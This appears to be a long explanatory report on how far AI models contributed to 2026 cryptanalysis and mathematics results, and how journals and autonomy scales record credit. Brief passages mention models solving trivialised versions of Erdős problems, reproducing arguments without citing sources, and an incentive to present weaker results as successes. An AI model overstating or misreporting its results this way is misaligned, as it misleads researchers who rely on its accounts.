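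He ran the job like one of his software projects. He first extracted an outline of the algorithm and a list of requirements from the paper. He then built the program in small steps with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and checked the steps with automatic tests and a toy version of HAWK. He finds it extremely useful to have models from different companies check each other, because they were trained differently.

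After two days, most of the algorithm was in place, but the experiments had stalled. The attack repeats a randomised procedure until it succeeds, so its running time depends on how many attempts it needs. Nelson and colleagues had argued that this number grows roughly as the cube of the scheme's size (256 for HAWK-256), so doubling the size should require about eight times as many attempts. Saarinen measured a related quantity, the class number, on two tiny versions. Its average rose from 242 at size 8 to 87,330 at size 16, a factor of about 360.

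He also ran the attack, which succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. The size 16 result is weak evidence on its own, because 51 attempts would usually produce no successes even at the size 8 rate. The main evidence against the attack is the class numbers and the machine-checked argument that Saarinen added, which holds only under stated assumptions. In the resulting paper, Saarinen concludes that the attack is unlikely to threaten HAWK in its present form.

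Saarinen chose the target, the question, the order of work and the checks, and the models helped him turn the paper into a working program. He does not say whether he or a model traced the problem to the paper's fourth assumption, which was the key idea of the refutation. The number of prompts doesn't show who did, because a request to run another test counts the same as a correction to the mathematics.

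He complains that OpenAI and Anthropic make it sound "as if research science is done with single prompts". This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had published five messages and a record of earlier failures. It better describes the impression a reader would get from the headlines.

This year Saarinen and three doctoral students programmed three new signature schemes, spending one to two weeks on each. He estimates that the work would have taken five times as long without AI. He calls the method "semi-autonomous prompting". Anthropic also described the HAWK work as "semi-autonomous", meaning that one operator gave occasional guidance, so readers can infer little from the term alone about how often anyone stepped in.

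### A record, a quick check and a sudden drop

In the same talk, Saarinen described how his experiments with AI led to an improved key-recovery attack on some versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme from the 1970s. He used the attack to solve five challenges from a contest that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran in 2023 and 2024. Nobody had solved a challenge numbered above 83 before the contest closed, but Saarinen solved number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop.

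The advance is smaller than it looks from the numbers, which measure how long a crude brute-force search would take. The attack also works only for particular parameters, and Saarinen does not present it as a threat to Classic McEliece, the version that has become an international standard. But he checked the recovered keys with the contest's official scripts, so the solutions are real. He gives no prompt count for this work and does not say who had the idea. The work shows that people outside the companies that make the models can also find new attacks with AI.

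Some jobs seem to need much less steering. In August 2026 Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattice cryptography. Saarinen summarises his examination of it as three short questions and answers. The first answer was that one could formalise the algorithm but not the proof, because at least two steps looked wrong. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have since shown that the algorithm does not solve the problem. Saarinen may have shortened a longer exchange, but finding a suspicious step in a proof is a smaller job than building the whole algorithm and measuring how it scales.

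In Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green compares this unevenness to wading in a pond where the ground drops off sharply. The model is helpful up to a certain line, then becomes clueless, and the researcher has to continue without its help. He feels the line moving outwards, and says he could cite measurable progress over the previous five months on particular types of problem.

Green thinks that people doing advanced research can currently find the line easily. That is probably true of specialists working on their own problems, but it was less true of Nasr and Carlini, who needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was sound. Users without the relevant expertise may send fewer corrections because they can't see what needs correcting, so a small number of messages doesn't always mean the model is capable.

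### Two factoring records with a known method

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of these numbers as a challenge, and researchers have since used them to show how large a number they can factor. *New RSA number factored* explains that some are named by their length in decimal digits and others by their length in bits. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits.

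The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, when a team factored RSA-250. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the team used the number field sieve, run with the open-source program CADO-NFS. The computation took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of that team, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Six days later he published a technical description, which kjfriedo summarises for the Czech site Root.cz in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used the same sieve and a heavily optimised CADO-NFS, and moved the most demanding parts to graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. Lu stresses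 that this is not a new mathematical attack on RSA.

The second record came on 19 September from Stephen Weis, who co-wrote Anthropic's HAWK paper. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) writes only that he factored the number "with Claude". Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, adds that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Lu's description appeared ten days before Weis's record, so Weis could have read it before he began, but none of these accounts records whether he did.

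In both cases a person chose a number from a public list, a method specialists had used for decades and a program other people had written. Anyone could check the result by multiplying the two factors. People also supplied the hardware. Lu's computation used about 4,900 GPU-days over roughly two weeks, an average of 350 GPUs running continuously, and he puts the equivalent cost at $414,000. Weis's averaged about 1,100 GPUs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he ran it on idle machines.

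The agents contributed skilled, valuable engineering on a known method. Lu estimates that the sieving, the longest part of the computation, cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best publicly known approach. Neither record shows how much of the saving came from the agents, because moving the work to GPUs would have helped a human programmer too. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks attacks on RSA, describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

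Early reporting on the first record understated the AI's share, and an accurate account of who did what depended on Lu's willingness to write one. Lu had announced the factor on social media and attributed it to "good old paper and pencil". Before his technical description was out, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently used no AI, though it noted conflicting reports.

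Two months later, Google DeepMind's agents went beyond faster engineering and found two ways to make attacks on old 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, one for forging signatures and one for factoring. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they did this "working with cryptographers", so at least this developer did not present its result as the work of agents alone.

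### What the figures on unaided work count

Individual accounts can't show how often models need help. AI companies have begun to measure this in their own staff's work, which is AI research and programming rather than cryptanalysis. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the figure closest to a general rate of success without help. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company had been measuring this. The news site Decrypt reported a figure for Google DeepMind in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

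| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Over half | Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in which a person intervened at least once |
| Google DeepMind, October | About 88% | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute |
| OpenAI, November | 46% | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help in October |

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agent took. The three percentages also have different denominators. For example, if agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, with a person stepping in on 35 of those, then people intervened in 58% of the successes and the agents completed 25% of all the tasks unaided. The remaining 54% in OpenAI's November figure could include both failures and tasks that succeeded with help.

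In the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably favours work with a clear test, such as fixing a program, over work such as deciding which idea to pursue. If OpenAI used the same method in November, the 46% figure is least informative about the part of research that matters most in the HAWK and AES attacks. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

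OpenAI also uses "researcher" to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction". People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to nearly nine in ten changes. A change can therefore be almost entirely machine-written and still depend on a person, as Saarinen also says of his own work. The nine-in-ten figure counts a single correction the same as hours of joint work, so it doesn't measure how much the people did.

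Success also varied greatly with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The gap fits Green's description of ground that suddenly drops away. Differences between companies can't explain it, because both kinds of work took place inside OpenAI in the same period.

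Scientists elsewhere report a similar mixture of help and extra checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and respondents estimated that it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking what the models produced. Most of the survey team worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

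### Why the showcase results needed fewer messages

Part of the gap is due to the difference in models. Saarinen worked with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while Anthropic used the unreleased Mythos Preview. On CryptanalysisBench, which tested all models under the same conditions, Mythos 5 found several times as many genuine attacks on the hardest weakened versions as either of Saarinen's two models. A stronger model gets further without help. But Mythos 5 is not the model that found the HAWK and AES attacks, and nobody has reported how many prompts either Mythos model would need for Saarinen's task.

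The same benchmark isolates the effect of time. Given eight times as long, Mythos 5 mostly finished attacks it had already begun. That increase covers only a small part of the range of spending, since Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its results. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, so $100,000 would last that person six weeks. Green says he has neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend.

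A large computing budget can also replace steering. When a single agent takes a wrong turn, the person watching has a reason to correct it at once. In a team of agents, one can go wrong while another continues, as happened when one HAWK agent rejected the key idea. Some of Saarinen's prompts may have achieved with little computation what Anthropic achieved with much more, though no one has compared the two approaches on the same problem.

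The effect of the harness is harder to assess because no published experiment on cryptanalysis keeps the model and budget fixed and changes only the harness. Saarinen gave his models a sandbox, Sage and a large collection of papers, much as Anthropic did, and he used Claude Code, which Anthropic's harness resembles. The clearest difference is that Anthropic's agents could exchange messages and argue among themselves, while Saarinen directed the process. This could matter a great deal. When OpenAI described the scientific work of an older model, GPT-5, it warned that the model could be sensitive to its harness and to warm-up problems.

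Habit probably explains some of the prompts too. Saarinen worked in small steps because that is how he runs other projects, but he also had a good reason to here. He was testing someone else's algorithm, and if the model had implemented it slightly differently without his noticing, the result could have been a false refutation. The agents attacking HAWK, by contrast, were free to try anything, and a recovered key would prove that an attack worked. OpenAI's count of interventions also doesn't distinguish habit from need, because people sometimes step in when the agent would have managed alone. Separating the two would require leaving the model alone on a sample of the same tasks.

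The remaining explanation for the gap is selection. Companies announce the runs that worked, whereas Saarinen's remark about reliability covers all his attempts, so both can be accurate. If a model had a 5% chance of solving a hard problem without help, a company that tried 20 such problems would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A researcher who needed an answer to one particular problem would usually still have to steer the model. OpenAI described its GPT-5 examples as "curated illustrations", not a systematic sample. Anthropic has not published how many problems it tried before HAWK and AES, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gap selection explains.

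## Machine-checked results in lattice cryptography and mathematics

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The two researchers who had spent hundreds of hours checking the AES attack had said that a machine check would save most of that time. Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a theorem is true, but it can't show how anyone found the proof. Mathematicians faced the same problem on a larger scale in 2026, though for some mathematical results the developers disclosed more about what people had done.

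### One attack and three papers in favour of security

HAWK was a structured scheme, meaning that its lattice followed extra algebraic rules, which the July attack exploited. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards are also structured: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

One of the four papers gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice schemes. Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG published its verdict the same day the papers were published. The group is new and has 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

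The algorithm's running time depends on n, the size of each structured component of the lattice, and k, the number of components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the running time as quasi-polynomial, meaning that for a fixed k it grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower than exponential growth. If n doubles from 256 to 512, a running time of 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while a running time of n to the power log₂ n rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

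That comparison leaves out a factor in the exponent that depends on k and is very large. The panel estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The best earlier attacks are also far from feasible, but they need vastly less computation. The panel calls the scale of the new attack "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that outperform others only on inputs too large ever to occur in practice.

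The algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. The theorem therefore changes what cryptographers believe about structured lattices in general, but it doesn't make the ones in use easier to attack.

Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no faster quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this, together with the supporting theorems, meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured schemes are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched. The panel asks AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems held up and how much effort they put into each.

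The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it does not know whether an improved version will ever work at practical sizes. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since delay would leave people relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic still ranks both standards among the strongest available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

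### What outsiders know about how the models worked

In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models. The panel assessed the mathematics and its consequences, but its statement does not cover who posed the questions, how Anthropic ran the models or what people contributed. Anthropic had at least summarised the human input for the July attacks.

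Anthropic's list of what it did not find covers every mainstream lattice scheme, which suggests that somebody had the models work through the whole family. The attack therefore looks like one outcome of a survey rather than the product of a single well-chosen target. It is unclear whether a person or a model drew up the list.

Less is known about another group of discoveries, which are unrelated to the lattice papers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security partly depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in anyone's code. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

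The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging the models' share of what may be the year's most important cryptanalytic results. The statement credits "researchers" with finding the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", whereas in July Anthropic credited the model. People may have done more of the work this time, or the companies may have chosen more neutral words.

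Anthropic and OpenAI also don't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, neither company's model made much difference, because the other would have found them anyway.

### What a proof in Lean establishes

A Lean file contains a precise statement of a theorem and its proof. When a computer compiles the file, a small program at the centre of Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. If every step passes and no gap remains, the theorem follows. Lean had a serious bug in 2026, but it catches faulty steps far more reliably than a tired human reader.

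A formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard writes the theorem in two lines of Lean that look right but allow a, b and c to be zero. The resulting statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as well-formed.

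Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would quickly find that slip. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and the file looks correct.

A specialist can usually spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements are long. Axiom, an AI company, announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of code. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

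A Lean file can also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did.

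Cryptography has the same difficulty. The machine-checked theorem in the AES paper covered complete fingerprints, but the attack stores shortened ones. Writing about the lattice papers in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo warns that a theorem can be formally correct without being equivalent to every published claim. He links to a file named "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Google DeepMind attaches a similar warning to its *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to confirm that the statements match the originals.

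A machine-checked proof does not show who had the idea, even when its formal statement perfectly matches the intended theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Claude worked on it "largely autonomously" for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The work was remarkable, but the theorem was not new, since Andrew Wiles had published his proof in 1995.

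Translation into Lean has also become routine. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, give mathematicians basic prompts for translating any paper under 150 pages that relies only on itself and Lean's standard library. A few months earlier, they had needed specially designed workflows. Anyone can now have a model translate a human proof into Lean, so the fact that a model wrote a Lean proof doesn't show where the mathematics came from.

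Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry also used a computer-checked proof, in their case to refute the quantum algorithm that Daniel Simon published in August. Bernstein (2026) summarises their result as a lower bound of 2^(n/9) on the computation the algorithm needs divided by its chance of success. He puts an existing approach at about 2^(2n/9). The bound therefore allows some improvement on that approach, but the computation needed still grows exponentially. Once people could check the argument by machine, they no longer had to weigh one expert's reading of the paper against another's.

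### Open problems that someone had already solved

Lean can't detect that a result is old, so people have to search the literature. Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how much these searches matter in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They gave an agent built on Google's Gemini model 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. After the agent checked its own answers, 212 remained for people to examine.

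The experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and judged 137 fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them solved a version of the problem that Erdős could not have intended, often one that loose wording had made trivial. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught these 50 if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

Only 13 answers were correct in a meaningful sense, and for eight of those problems the literature already contained a solution. In some of these cases the agent had found the published solution, and in others it had produced its own proof. That left five apparently new results, some of them partial, from 700 problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its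 training data without identifying the source.

Nobody gave the agent mathematical hints, so its attempts were autonomous in the sense that matters most for credit. The human work came at the end, when specialists rejected about 15 answers for every one they kept. Without that review, a developer could have announced 63 correct solutions to open problems, and nearly all of those claims would have been misleading.

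### Ten questions with hidden answers

One way to rule out published solutions is to use unpublished questions, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues did in *First Proof* in February 2026. The eleven mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the encrypted answers online and released the key about a week later.

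A model could not have memorised these proofs, though it could still draw on closely related published work. The questions were better suited to models than most research is, because an expert had already judged each one interesting, stated it precisely and established that a short proof existed. Abouzaid and colleagues note that mathematics also includes choosing the question and developing a framework for it, which their test left out.

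Google DeepMind entered its agent Aletheia and reported that the agent had no human help with the mathematics. Most of the experts consulted accepted its answers to six of the ten questions, though they disagreed about one of the six. The agent returned no solution to the other four, so people did not have to refute bad proofs for them.

OpenAI entered an internal model and thought at least five of the model's answers were probably correct. It described its supervision as limited and said that staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts. Staff had also asked the model to expand or clarify proofs after hearing from experts, passed material between it and ChatGPT, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts.

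This description is more useful than the phrase "project management" in Anthropic's account of HAWK, because a reader can classify each item. Picking the best attempt is selection, and asking for a clearer proof is nontechnical steering. Telling a model which of its strategies looks promising comes close to technical guidance, because the person has to judge the mathematics. The two companies' scores are therefore not directly comparable, even though both companies attempted the same ten questions in the same week.

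### OpenAI's four thousand problems

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. One was the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

OpenAI had announced many of these results without details, and mathematicians objected. An independent advisory group collected more than 600 survey replies and published recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians expect authors to understand, check and answer for their own proofs, but the group pointed out that someone can now prompt a model for an argument they can neither follow nor verify. Such a person is unlikely to have supplied the argument's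 central idea, so their lack of understanding is fairly good evidence that the model worked independently.

The October release followed some of this advice. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would publish statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing effort and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the papers into 372 results. About 9% of the problems led to a published result.

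Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, records an earlier warning in the repository's notes that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

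The result looks less impressive once the number of attempts is known. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, five times as high. The average published result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but if the unsuccessful attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each success. Nobody can do this calculation for HAWK, AES or the lattice papers without knowing how many other targets the models tried.

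OpenAI says that one agent working from one prompt produced almost all the results, according to a Scientific American passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The Navier–Stokes solution, by contrast, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. One of the exceptions in October was the model's proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, stay out of a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure.

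A single prompt could contain only the conjecture, or it could add a page of advice on how to attack it. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. If OpenAI chose its ten best examples, they may not represent the other 362. It is plausible that the prompts contained no expert hints, because such hints would be hard to write for 4,000 problems across most of mathematics, but few readers can check this for a particular theorem.

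### When a bare problem statement is enough

The table shows what the developers reported for each project. The success rates are not comparable, because the models improved a great deal between January and October and the problems differed in difficulty.

| Project | Problems | Outcome | Human input after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Erdős problems | 700 | 13 meaningful answers, 5 of them apparently new | Experts graded answers and searched the literature |
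| Google DeepMind on First Proof | 10 | 6 accepted by most experts | None on the mathematics |
| OpenAI on First Proof | 10 | At least 5 probably correct, by its own estimate | Suggested retries, requests for clarification, choice of best attempt |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 full or partial results | Almost always none, according to OpenAI |

In all four cases, people had formulated the problem before the model started. A good conjecture reflects the work of people who noticed a pattern, found the right way to express it and persuaded others that it mattered, sometimes over decades. The model received the product of that work in a sentence or two. When the wording was slightly wrong, as in 50 of the Erdős answers, the model could solve the problem as written without answering the intended question.

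"Find a better attack on AES" is a much looser request. An attack can be better because it needs less time, data or memory, breaks more rounds, or assumes a less powerful attacker, and these goals often conflict. The main version of the seven-round attack saves time but does not reduce the largest of its time, data and memory requirements. The November lattice algorithm is a large improvement as n grows but is much worse than earlier methods at n = 256. Each result meets a request for a faster attack under one interpretation but not under another, so someone has to decide which interpretation counts.

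A loose goal also gives the model more ways to drift. During the AES work, the model proposed switching to another cipher, which would be a reasonable choice for a cryptanalyst. A model working on a specific conjecture has fewer alternatives, although it can settle for a special case, as happened in about a quarter of OpenAI's October results. These special-case results resemble attacks on reduced-round ciphers, since both are partial progress on an easier problem and may or may not lead to a solution of the full one.

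Conjectures have another advantage: a disproof counts as an answer. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results. A failed search for an attack usually yields nothing to publish, because it does not prove that the scheme is secure. This creates an incentive to stop early or to present something weaker as a success. Anthropic's three supportive lattice papers are an exception, because mathematicians can state some questions about the foundations of these schemes as theorems.

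The two fields are also becoming harder to separate. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use another OpenAI result, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. These attacks are separate from Anthropic's and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Because they rely on a general theorem about computation, a full account of them would have to credit a model's earlier result as prior work.

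Some cryptanalysis problems need no more human direction than mathematics does. CryptanalysisBench defines each goal as an exact game, and models broke many weak schemes using one standard set of instructions. The HAWK question was nearly as precise, because van Gent and Pulles had narrowed it to whether anyone could compute an extra symmetry from the public key. Nobody had posed a comparable question about seven-round AES, and in that project a researcher repeatedly had to tell the model what would count as success.

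## How to judge the model's share of a result

The researcher who repeatedly told the model what would count as success contributed to the AES attack, but how much is hard to say. Matthew Green lists "who should get credit for these new results" among his open questions in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Journals, conferences and mathematicians have devised several ways to record who did what, but each omits something relevant to this case.

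### Contributor roles and disclosure rules

Many journals use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles, to show what each author did. The roles include software, validation, supervision and writing the original draft, and a journal can mark each contribution as leading, equal or supporting. The list suits laboratory science better than cryptanalysis, since it has no role for proving a theorem. The closest role to having the key idea is "conceptualization", which also includes setting research goals. For the AES attack, it would cover both the researcher who named the cipher to attack and the model that found the Möbius Bridge. CRediT also has no role for people whose earlier papers a result depends on, so van Gent and Pulles would not appear in the list for HAWK.

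The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lets authors create content with generative AI if they fully disclose it, according to ACM RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. The policy's sample statement names the tool and lists what it generated, such as text, code or data. An author could follow this example without revealing whether the main idea came from the model.

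Cryptographers publish much of their work through the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the Asiacrypt conference. Asiacrypt's *Policy on use of AI tools by authors* broadly adopts the ACM's rules. Authors who use AI for more than basic editing should describe all AI-related edits and include the model version and the prompts, as far as they can. Anthropic published less than this about HAWK. But the policy's summary is about editing a manuscript, and it is unclear what the policy would require of someone who wrote every word of a paper about an attack that a model had found. In July 2026 cryptographers were still debating the wider issue in an IACR forum thread called "IACR in the Age of AI".

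Two other venues ask for more. PoPETs, which publishes research on privacy technology, requires authors to disclose AI use to reviewers and readers. It does not accept AI tools as authors, and it treats hallucinations and fabrication as research misconduct. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has a sample disclosure that lists the tasks for which the authors used generative AI and, separately, the tasks for which they did not. The second list is useful because, without it, a task missing from the first could be one the authors did themselves or one for which they forgot to mention the model.

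Mathematicians have gone furthest in setting common standards. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and colleagues drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). They ask authors to disclose their tools and computing resources, to actively look for the sources behind a result, and to admit in the paper when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily.

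That last recommendation addresses Straznickas and Weis's point in the HAWK paper that AI-assisted work makes proper attribution harder. Human authors usually remember at least some of the papers that gave them an idea, but a model may reproduce an idea without its source, and an operator from outside the field may not recognise it. HAWK's designers could help with attribution because they knew the literature and had written part of it. The published paper compares the attack with earlier work in five subsections, and a footnote credits two other researchers with a single technical term. Few AI-assisted papers will have reviewers who know the sources so well.

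In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) says he thinks mathematicians should publish their prompts, the exact version of the model and the harness, though the field's current norms don't require it. He warns that prompting could otherwise become a secret art, like the solution of the cubic equation, which 16th-century mathematicians kept to themselves. He mainly wants others to be able to learn from the method, but the same information would let readers judge how much help the model had.

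### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy scale is meant to summarize the disclosed facts about a result as a grade. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a scale with three levels, based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At level H, people produced the core mathematics and AI played a minor part. At level C, both contributed something essential. At level A, AI produced the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention".

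A second scale rates the significance of the result from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark that comes once in a generation. Separate scales keep a trivial result from looking important just because a machine found it alone. Feng and colleagues rate four of their agent's answers to Erdős problems A0, meaning the agent found them autonomously but they have negligible novelty. They rated none of their own results above 2, the level for publishable research.

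The significance scale relies partly on mathematics journals, so it is awkward to apply to cryptanalysis. An applied cryptographer commenting on Green's post suggests judging a contribution by how much it matters in practice and how new its ideas are. The HAWK attack matters far more in practice than the AES attack, because it led to the withdrawal of a scheme that might have become a standard, but the two are much closer in the novelty of their ideas.

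The AES attack's rating on the autonomy scale depends on what "essential" means. If an intervention is essential only when it supplies some of the mathematics, the attack rates A, because none of the five published messages supplied any. If an intervention is essential whenever the result would not have happened without it, the attack probably rates C.

Feng and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which talking to a model leads a mathematician to a key idea but the model contributes no mathematics. They rate such a result H, even if the research might never have happened without AI. Counting only people's mathematical contributions in the same way puts the AES attack at level A. This is consistent, but a level A result may still have needed a person, so the grade does not mean that the model would have succeeded alone. Level A also includes Erdős answers in which people corrected minor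 inaccuracies. If those corrections concerned the mathematics, the most modest reading of "without human direction" would exclude those answers.

Other scales define full autonomy in different ways. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, a researcher still provides the question, outlines a plan and occasionally corrects the agent's course. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model that a team built with AI's help, reserves the top level for systems that also choose their own research objectives. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a similar requirement for the highest of its six levels and warns that the levels do not measure intelligence or scientific merit.

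The AES work could reach the top of the first scale but not of the other two, because a researcher chose the cipher. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 that also takes into account who has the authority to accept a result. The AES work would probably rate only 2 on that scale, which means that AI does substantial parts of the research but people decide whether the result is sound. A claim that a system reached "the highest level of autonomy" is therefore uninformative unless it names the scale.

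A single grade also hides differences between the parts of a project. *ZGCM-1* rates each kind of task separately on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was typically at level 2 and never above level 3. Autonomy also varied within the AES work, where it was high for developing the fingerprint but low for choosing the target and deciding whether the attack was sound.

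### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues also proposed the human-AI interaction card, which lists in order what the people and the model each did and links to the raw prompts and outputs. One of their cards is for a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry. It records three human requests to the agent Aletheia, each for the constants in a different family of cases, and Aletheia returned a fully correct solution each time.

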